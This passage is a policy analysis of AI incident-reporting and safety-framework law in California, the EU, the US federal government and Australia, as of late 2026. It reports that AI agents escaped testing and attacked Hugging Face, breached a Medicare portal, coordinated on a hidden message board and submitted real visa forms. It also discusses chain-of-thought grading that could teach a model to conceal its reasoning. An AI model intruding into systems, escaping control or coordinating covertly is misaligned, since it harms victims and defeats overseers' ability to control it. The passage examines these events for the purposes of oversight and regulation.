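The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. The company then updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report is due within 60 days after that, and the follow-up must include a root cause analysis. This is close to the phased duty that Wei and Heim recommend, and it requires much more than California does. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, according to Punto Informatico's Italian report *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A company that hasn't signed must still report under Article 55, but could more easily dispute what "undue delay" means.

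Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A provider must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the incident and its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must do so within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, according to SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024). The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers report to the authorities of the country where the incident happened, and those that fail to report can be fined up to the same maximum as under Article 55, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

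The European Commission expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, Article 73 will probably cover few systems. It would not have covered the Hugging Face attack in any case, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had not put them on the market as a high-risk system.

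### Did OpenAI have to notify the EU?

OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. A company may report as a precaution or to keep a regulator's goodwill, so the notice alone is weak evidence that European law covers what California's does not, though it is sometimes cited for that.

One dispute is whether the attack did the kind of harm that defines a serious incident. Fischer and Presta doubt that it did, because it killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but they are not binding. The code also lists cyberattacks, so OpenAI, as a signatory, had good reason to report within five days, by 25 July. A court could still decide that the code and the guidelines go further than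 the Act allows.

The other dispute is about testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Because of this exemption, many experts think the Act does not apply to these incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a German report. A Commission official replied that the EU does not apply its rules during the testing phase, but that the rules do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

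The official's reading makes practical sense, because a hacked company suffers the same damage whether or not the attacker was being tested. The text of the Act supports it less clearly. The Act describes real-world testing as something a developer does on purpose, to gather data on how a system performs outside a laboratory, and an agent that breaks out against its developer's wishes does not fit that description well.

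In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Lawfare, 2026), Herbosch and Hannes Bastians argue that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. One of the two models behind the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already publicly available, so an exemption for work before release fits it poorly. If an unreleased model had carried out the same attack alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument that the exemption covered the whole episode. The duty to report would then depend on which model escaped, which would be odd because developers often test their most capable models with fewer safeguards than the public versions have.

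The AI Office has acted as if it has jurisdiction. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August, about three weeks after the attack. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the recipients. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relays the Euronews report without verifying it, both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office considered insufficient.

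Such a request can produce more information than an incident report. It has a deadline, and the Commission can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the information is still insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model. By mid-October, the Commission had not found that either company had broken the Act.

Arnold and Llerena point out that the EU's AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. A US agency could therefore learn about an incident at a Californian company from the Commission, even though it had no right to demand a report itself.

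### Should the threshold be lower?

A Cal OES spokesperson defended the present threshold, telling Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to capture every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. AI companies face the same phishing emails and stolen passwords as other firms. An emergency office has little use for a report on each of these, and too many trivial reports could cause it to miss a serious one. All 50 states already require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data.

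Governor Gavin Newsom's office adds that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve. The law requires the state's technology department to recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, which determine who is covered. But this annual review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to revisit that definition on its own initiative.

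State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, wants a stronger law. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack, though this is less certain than he suggests. The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report events such as a model acting on its own or a critical failure of its controls, but only if the event demonstrably increased the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Lawyers could have argued over that condition much as they now argue over SB 53's. Wiener was also running for Congress when he made the claim, and had an interest in defending his vetoed bill.

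Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI puts more weight on what SB 1047 would have required before an incident. He argues that the state could have started work on mandatory audits and duties to prevent a loss of control. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but, since the attack, have called for SB 53 to be strengthened. They have a commercial reason for this as well as a public one. As Arnold and Llerena note, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet, and a compulsory rule would place the same burden on OpenAI's competitors.

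Some people oppose a state law but not regulation itself. Representative Ro Khanna, one of the members of Congress who urged Newsom to reject SB 1047, said he did not regret doing so because he prefers federal rules.

Arnold and Llerena propose requiring reports of a wider range of incidents when each report demands less of the developer. If a report requires only a date and a paragraph, a state can ask for one whenever an event is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in a dangerous field or exposes a security failure, and reserve the narrow categories for fuller disclosures. They would let an agency adjust the list of reportable events by regulation, since an event that is surprising in 2026 may be routine and well understood two years later. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports, so that engineers dealing with an incident don't have to stop and write to the government.

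*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the think tank GovAI, recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It would also require independent investigation of sufficiently serious cases and more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Hugging Face, for example, could not tell at first whose agents had attacked it. The brief also criticizes the European rules for not requiring independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

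Cal OES's objection is persuasive against a rule covering every cybersecurity incident, but few of its critics want one. In the Hugging Face incident, the attack came from the AI company's own product. A reporting threshold could include such attacks and exclude phishing emails, and federal agencies wrote a similar definition in October.

### Compulsory in tone, voluntary in law

No federal law imposes a general duty on AI developers to report dangerous behaviour. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists the federal and state rules that can apply in particular cases. A public company must tell investors about a material cybersecurity incident, and a company that loses certain health or financial data must notify the people affected or a regulator. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that conceals known dangers while advertising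 its safety. But a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if no data leaked and no investor or consumer was harmed.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers on 9 October that they must disclose incidents immediately. It named no penalty, and a task force's announcement cannot create a legal duty, but the statement may still influence companies that want government contracts or fear stricter rules. A few days later, according to Hoefer, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents.

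The most precise federal text so far is explicitly voluntary. On 16 October the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI and defines two kinds of event:

- A *control incident* is a significant "uninstructed" action by an agent that breaches the rules or safeguards by which its operator limits the task or keeps humans in charge. It counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company.
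- A *control near miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If a criminal tricks an agent into stealing files, the agencies do not treat the theft as a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble. The theft may still be a cybersecurity incident, in which the target is a computer system or its data.

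The definition does not require injury, a minimum amount of damage or proof of deception. The table applies it, along with the Californian and European thresholds, to several events from 2026 and to a hypothetical developer that skips a safety evaluation. Apart from the official decision on Hugging Face, the entries are interpretations of the definitions.

| Event | Critical safety incident in California? | Serious incident in the EU? | Control incident under the federal practices? |
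|---|---|---|---|
| Agents attack Hugging Face | No, according to Cal OES | Disputed | Yes |
| An agent breaks into Australia's Medicare portal | Very unlikely, as nobody was hurt | Doubtful, as the effect was minor | Yes |
| A model submits real visa forms | Very unlikely | Doubtful | Very probably |
| Agents use a hidden message board before the attack | Only if this was deception that showed a greater risk of catastrophe | No, as it had done no harm yet | Yes, or at least a near miss |
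| Staff skip a safety evaluation | No | No | No, because people broke the rule and not an agent |

Even the widest definition of an incident does not cover a skipped evaluation. The federal agencies ask for reports of the equivalents of the chlorine plant's leak and stuck valve, but not of its missed test. California can still fine a large developer for such a lapse if it breaks the developer's own published framework.

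National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out three reporting practices, which concern the affected parties, the government and the public. It says a developer should notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised, including those the agents only passed through to reach another target, and share timelines and transcripts with the people responding at those organisations. The developer should first meet any legal duty to report, for example to CISA or the police, and then voluntarily share information about incidents and near misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, because an account of the damaged computers alone would not explain why the event was unusual.

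No law requires developers to follow these practices, but a court deciding whether a developer acted reasonably could use them as a benchmark. Candid reports can also create legal risk for the developer. As Hoefer observes, they set out what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want to establish.

Federal guidance can also become binding through SB 53. Cal OES can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then choose to follow the federal text instead of the state procedure, but if it makes that choice and doesn't comply, it breaks state law. The October practices define incidents more broadly than SB 53 does, but a document that only recommends reporting might not count as equivalent.

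### Bills in Congress and a review in Australia

One bill before Congress would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by their systems, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Merken and Scarcella report that its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Another proposal would establish a duty of care and let the commerce secretary demand evidence that companies are taking precautions. The FRONTIER Act would replace state rules with federal ones.

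None of these had created a clear federal duty by 30 November, when Fischer and Presta described the gap. Like the whistleblower bill, they will lapse if they have not passed by early January 2027, just as the New York and Illinois laws take effect. Developers will therefore probably have to follow three state laws with two different deadlines for at least some time. If a later Congress revives the FRONTIER Act, and it displaces the state duties but keeps a high threshold for what counts as an incident, officials could receive fewer reports than they would under the state laws.

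Since OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, the Australian government has accepted a review that recommends it consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents. It has not yet settled a threshold, deadline or penalty.

Those choices would have mattered in the Medicare case. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August but did not give notice until 10 September. Counting from 12 August, a 72-hour deadline would have required notice by 15 August, and a 15-day deadline by 27 August. But if Australia had copied California's definition along with its deadline, OpenAI would probably not have had to report the breach, because the agent had not hurt anyone.

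## What happens when an AI developer breaks its own safety procedure?

A developer that skips a safety evaluation has no incident to report if nothing visible goes wrong, but it may still have broken the law. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

### The developer writes its own rule

According to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026), SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it assesses catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights and governs internal use of its models. The law does not list tests that a model has to pass, and the company decides how much to promise on each point. Suppose one developer promises to evaluate every new model before its staff start using it, and a rival promises to evaluate its models "regularly". If both skip the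 evaluation of a new model, only the first has clearly broken its framework.

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a watchdog that finds a violation can do little more than publicise it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

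A developer that skips a promised evaluation commits one violation by failing to follow its framework, and a second if it then falsely announces that it complied. The second is harder to prove because the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that sincerely misreads an ambiguous promise may therefore have a defence.

### No duty to confess

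SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the state that it has broken its framework. A US nuclear operator, by contrast, must generally report within 60 days that it ran its plant in a condition its technical specifications prohibit, even if nobody was hurt.

Other documents that California requires could expose a breach indirectly. When a large developer releases a new model, it has to publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework. It must also send Cal OES confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the California Legislature. A skipped evaluation would leave a gap in these documents, but readers would notice it only if they knew exactly what the company had promised.

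The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to requiring companies to report their own lapses. Companies that sign it must assess at least once a year whether they have followed their safety frameworks, and record any failures and the reasons for them. The AI Office can ask for that record. But a missed step is not a serious incident, so it does not trigger a reporting deadline.

In August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California State Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, the state's AI law, Mission Local reports.

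### How Anthropic handles suspected breaches

Anthropic first published its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, more than two years before California's law took effect. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets out what happens when an employee suspects a breach.

The employee can report it anonymously or by name. Possible recipients include the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the options must include a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, document the report and its findings, and protect the employee from retaliation.

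The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those the investigation did not confirm. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly and "may" notify the public. About once a year, it commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe. Anthropic's (2026) expanded internal reporting rules, published in March, let staff ask informally whether something might be a breach.

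Anthropic's process resembles a nuclear plant's corrective action programme, except that no government inspector reads the entries. The public learns of a breach only if the company decides to disclose it.

### Three days late

Anthropic first disclosed breaches of its own safety policy in October 2024, when no law penalised them. It had reviewed its first year under the policy and found four shortfalls.

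| Shortfall | Anthropic's explanation | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Its latest evaluations finished three days after the three-month limit | The extra time made the tests better | The limit became six months |
| Staff replaced placeholder tests of a model's autonomy without amending the policy | The wording was ambiguous, and the new tests were stronger | The new policy removed the ambiguity |
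| Some tests lacked basic ways of bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer | The risk of badly underestimating the model was low | Staff began tracking such gaps |
| Tests in one field were not designed to establish a required safety margin, equal to a sixfold scale-up of the model | Existing methods could not predict the margin with confidence | A general requirement replaced the fixed margin |

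Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible for one of them, a test that finished three days late. But it responded to three of them by rewriting the rule. The two lessons it drew were that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed to track its compliance better.

Changing a rule after breaking it can be the right decision. Anthropic found that the three-month limit had pushed its teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly or improving their methods. A deadline that leads to rushed evaluations may make a company less safe. However, Anthropic itself decided that the deadline was wrong, after missing it.

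### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic has since disclosed a much larger lapse. Version 3 of its policy, adopted in February 2026, introduced *Risk Reports*, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models every three to six months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the second report, published on 14 August.

Anthropic uses automated filters to block conversations that could help someone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer would have seen a dangerous conversation. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, often poorly.

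Anthropic later had an AI model search the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tested the models' limits, and 62 came from elsewhere. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but that it made it more likely that other gaps remained undiscovered. It also corrected its first Risk Report, which had overlooked the contractor platforms, and changed its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low".

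This probably breached the policy in force at the time. Since October 2024, Anthropic had allowed weaker filters for internal use and for sufficiently trusted users, provided it controlled access and monitored what they did. The contractors' conversations had no such monitoring. Anthropic could still argue over who counted as "sufficiently trusted", since that was for the company to judge.

The August report also covered mistakes in training. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's review, discusses one involving the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers try not to reward or punish this text during training, because a model might learn to write reasoning that pleases the grader and conceals what it is doing. Anthropic found it had exposed the text to grading in 0.2% of training episodes for one recent model and 5.1% for another, Claude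 Mythos Preview. It had earlier believed it had eliminated almost all such exposure, but then found more.

Version 3 requires Anthropic to discuss noteworthy cases in which its safeguards deviated from those described in its previous Risk Report. Anthropic imposed this duty on itself, and disclosure follows the reports' publication schedule, with no set deadline after a lapse is discovered. The August report covered events up to 15 July. If a safeguard failed on 16 July, Anthropic could wait to disclose it until the next report, which might not appear until mid-February 2027, seven months later.

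Anthropic also chooses what to redact. It had one of its models compare a draft with internal documents, and it published the model's criticisms. One was that the company had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave.

### A deadline that starts when the company decides

Outsiders have accused Anthropic of a breach that the company has not itself listed. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy required the company to publish a discussion of the risks when it "publicly" deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. The company also had to publish such a discussion within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models.

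Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The company published its discussion of the risks on 7 April, when it announced the model. By then, partners such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase had been using it for several weeks. A discussion forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that giving the model to these partners was probably a public deployment, in which case the discussion came weeks late. Anthropic's policy did not define "public deployment". One commenter replied that the natural meaning of "public" is that ordinary people can use the model, which they could not.

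The post makes a more cautious claim about the 30-day rule. If the period had started on 24 February, it would have ended on 26 March, 12 days before Anthropic published. But it started only when Anthropic "determined" that the model posed such risks, and the policy set no deadline for that decision. A company can meet this kind of reporting deadline by taking longer to decide. The SEC's cybersecurity rule has a similar weakness.

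### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic has an anonymous internal reporting channel, as California requires of every large frontier developer. Under OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, any employee can also report a suspected breach, and the company promises to investigate and take corrective action. In its 2025 framework, xAI promised anonymous reporting of noncompliance and protection from retaliation. But according to thezvi, Elon Musk has said that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety, which makes it hard to tell who would investigate a report. The 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta focused on how the companies assess and approve models.

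Anthropic's written process stands out mainly for its quarterly updates to the board and its yearly outside review. Anthropic has also disclosed more than its rivals. The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack included warnings that OpenAI staff had missed, but the company published it after the victim had gone to the police. Anthropic's contractor problem, by contrast, had no known victim.

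### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

A watchdog prompted the first public test of SB 53's penalty for developers that break their own safety frameworks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, meaning it might help someone cause significant harm by hacking.

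The Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety promises, alleged that this rating required OpenAI to add safeguards against *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It argued that OpenAI had therefore broken its own framework, and so violated SB 53.

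OpenAI denied this. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combines high cybersecurity risk with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts agreed.

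The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already scored highest in the world on autonomy tests. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who had read the documents, did not find them ambiguous at all.

OpenAI also treated uncertainty about cybersecurity differently from uncertainty about autonomy. In the model's safety report, OpenAI wrote that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level for cybersecurity, but it applied that level's safeguards anyway. It also lacked a definitive test for autonomy, but in that case it relied on indirect tests and did not add the extra safeguards. That may have been a reasonable technical judgement, but the framework gave outsiders little basis for checking it.

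The allegation remains officially unresolved. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty over the release is publicly known. Even if the allegation is correct, OpenAI could argue that any statement it made about its compliance was based on an honest reading of unclear wording. That argument would not excuse a failure to follow the framework, because the good-faith exemption covers only statements.

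### What the attorney general is investigating

Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation of OpenAI. Mission Local reports that it concerns the attack on Hugging Face, and there is no public evidence that it also covers the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

It could still raise the same question. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards at issue in February, which are meant to protect against misalignment in models that it uses internally on a large scale. Cal OES's decision that the attack was not reportable would not prevent Bonta from suing, because a developer can break its framework without causing a critical safety incident. OpenAI's earlier defence might also be harder to repeat, because hundreds of agents coordinating an attack look much more autonomous than a coding assistant. But Bonta would have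 to show which promise OpenAI broke.

### Why a precise promise is risky

A developer that makes precise promises has more ways to fail. Suppose two equally careful companies each have a 95% chance of keeping any given promise in a year. One has made 40 promises that an outsider could check, and the other has made five. The first would average two breaches a year and have only a 13% chance of a year without any (0.95^40). The second would average 0.25 breaches and have a 77% chance of a year without any (0.95^5). A regulator that ranked companies by how few breaches they reported would usually favor the company with vaguer promises.

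SB 53 gives developers another reason not to report their own lapses, because each confirmed breach can bring a fine and the law doesn't reduce the fine for self-reporting. If Anthropic now published a list of lapses like its October 2024 one, but covering its legally binding framework, it could be giving the attorney general evidence for four claims. The fines would be trivial for a company of its size, but a public finding that it broke the law might matter more.

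Developers can lower the risk without lying by writing "regularly" in place of "every three months", starting a deadline from their own decision, or keeping ambitious promises out of the document that the state enforces. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. It says it does this to keep the policy focused on the gravest risks. The separation also means that breaking the policy, which is the better-known document, does not automatically expose Anthropic to SB 53's penalty for breaking a framework.

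A company can also drop a promise before having to keep it. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3 removed that general commitment, and Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful competitors could set the pace. The new policy also includes a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic calls public goals rather than hard commitments. Anthropic can miss one without breaking the policy, but it has to report the failure.

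Developers can also change their thresholds. In May 2026 Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons from models that could "significantly help" dangerous groups to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. It said the new wording better matched the danger it had in mind. In August it reported that its models might give such groups significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The same finding could have meant that the models had crossed the old one.

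The usual reply is that companies make these changes in public and are criticized for them. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic promises to publish changes to its policy by the day they take effect, and it keeps old versions online with a log of what changed. Anyone can compare the versions, and the Midas Project does this for several companies. Criticism sometimes leads to revisions. After readers complained that two passages of version 3.0 were unclear, Anthropic rewrote both within six weeks.

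Admitting mistakes can also earn a company some credit. Parts of the August report alarmed Thezvi, but he came away with a slightly better opinion of Anthropic because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and less willingness to admit them. Yet he also expects any leading developer to change a threshold once a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would allow such changes but wants a much higher bar for them, especially just before a model's release.

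Publicity is a weaker check than its defenders suggest. It did not stop Anthropic from withdrawing its pledge to pause, which the company did openly and despite criticism. California gives developers 30 days after a change to publish it, so a developer could weaken a rule, release a model under the new version and publish the change afterwards. Critics can also only compare a promise with conduct they can see. The Midas Project could challenge the release of GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI had published a safety report on it, but no outsider could have known from Anthropic's policy that the filters on its contractor platforms were off.

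## What would notices, replies and corrective deadlines look like for AI developers?

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident, but not to fix the cause by a set date. A US nuclear operator that receives a notice of violation generally has to tell the regulator what it will fix and when it will comply, and inspectors can return to check. For AI developers, only the European Union has anything close to this, and by early December 2026 it had not used its strongest powers.

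### What the EU can demand after a report

Under the EU's Code of Practice (European Commission, 2025), a company must keep updating its report on a serious incident until the incident is "resolved", meaning that the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The code sets no deadline for adopting these measures, so a company could take a year over a repair and still meet every reporting deadline by sending an update every four weeks. The company also decides for itself when the incident is resolved, and nobody has to test the repair first.

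OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their July incidents before going public, officials said at a briefing covered in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 6 November the Commission still had to ask both companies how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, and that her officials had learned of some cases from the press.

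The AI Office can request information, then run its own evaluation of a model, and then require the company to take measures, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Wilson Sonsini writes that the office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues". These can be slow. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, The Next Web reports.

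Since August the European Commission has been able to demand access to a company's AI model by a set date. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this access to include the model's weights and source code, and anything else the company's own employees can use. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging that would record what the testers do.

Before the Commission can fine a company, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer. These findings are the nearest equivalent of the NRC's notice of violation. A nuclear operator must answer the notice by explaining how it is correcting the violation and giving a date for full compliance, whereas an AI company may use its answer only to defend itself, or choose not to answer.

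Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission order a company to take corrective measures or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before ordering measures against a systemic risk, the Commission must evaluate the model and find serious and substantiated cause for concern. If the company offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding. It can reopen a closed case if the measures don't work or the company breaks its commitments. It can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings only if it finds an apparent breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest.

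Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, though a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing their answers. Bloomberg's unnamed sources suggested that the incidents might count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. By then, more than four months had passed since OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, as saying that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years.

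### The White House Accord

On 29 September Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It is a single page and voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
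- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors

Under the accord, the internal team and the board committee must both ensure that any issues are "remediated", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The accord sets no deadline for this.

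The companies accepted some dates at a White House meeting on 3 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls. They promised only that they "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

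A company could meet all these dates and still leave a known fault unrepaired, because the dates apply to setting up the oversight, not to repairs. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also creates no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company could therefore choose and pay its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did. The administration has not said how it will monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

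Illinois will add audits under SB 315 from January 2027. An audit can show that a company hasn't finished a repair, but someone with the power to give orders still has to act on the finding.

### Who can set a binding date?

| Arrangement | Can it compel a repair by a date? |
|---|---|
| EU measures under Article 93 | Yes. The Commission would set the date and could fine a company that ignored it |
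| EU interim measures | Partly. The Commission can stop a model's sale at once, but only in urgent cases |
| EU Code of Practice | No. The deadlines apply to reports |
| California's SB 53 | Not directly. The attorney general can seek a fine if a large developer breaks its own framework |
| Illinois audits | Not by themselves |
| White House Accord | No |
| Federal practices of October 2026 | No. They are voluntary |

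### What GovAI would change

The think tank's September brief, by Zaheed Kara, starts from an awkward fact. Several jurisdictions already required incident reports, yet the public learned of the recent AI incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that AI agents had breached, and the developers themselves. GovAI makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
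2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan their repairs, check that they carry them out, and make sure that the whole industry learns the lessons.

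An independent investigation with legal backing could have covered what METR and Redwood Research agreed to leave out of their inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, such as whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work. The EU's rules for outside experts could serve as a test of independence. They require the Commission to consider any shared ownership, management or resources, and any contracts with the developer over at least the previous 12 months. Under that test, METR would probably have had to explain its free use of OpenAI's models.

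Developers can fairly object to the cost of investigating every odd event. METR's analysis used roughly $400,000 worth of model access, plus staff time. That is less than half of California's maximum fine for one violation. The largest developers could easily afford it, but a smaller company might not be able to, which is a good reason to reserve full investigations for serious cases, as GovAI does.

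Data retention matters because, as act legal explains, early signs of an incident are often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a company notices it. Companies that sign the EU code must keep their documentation of a serious incident for at least five years, but this helps only if the raw records survive until somebody recognises the incident. The federal practices are more specific and recommend preserving model weights, intermediate versions of the model, network logs and actions that safeguards blocked, to the extent that an investigation needs them.

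Storing everything would be expensive, but storing only the basic logs may not be. If the log of one agent's run took up a megabyte, a billion runs would fill a petabyte, which is manageable for a company that trains frontier models. Copies of the models and test environments take up far more space. A sensible rule could require developers to keep all logs for a short time, and to keep these copies long term only for suspicious runs.

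Legal confidentiality could be a bigger obstacle than storage. National Law Review advises companies to consider running incident investigations under their lawyers' direction, so that courts can't obtain the results. A regulator would therefore need a clear right to the factual analysis, even when lawyers directed the investigation.

### The Medicare breach as a worked example

The following illustrative sequence starts from a real event. An OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 19 June 2026, and OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August. The regulator is imaginary, as is its rule that developers must keep their agents out of systems they have no permission to enter.

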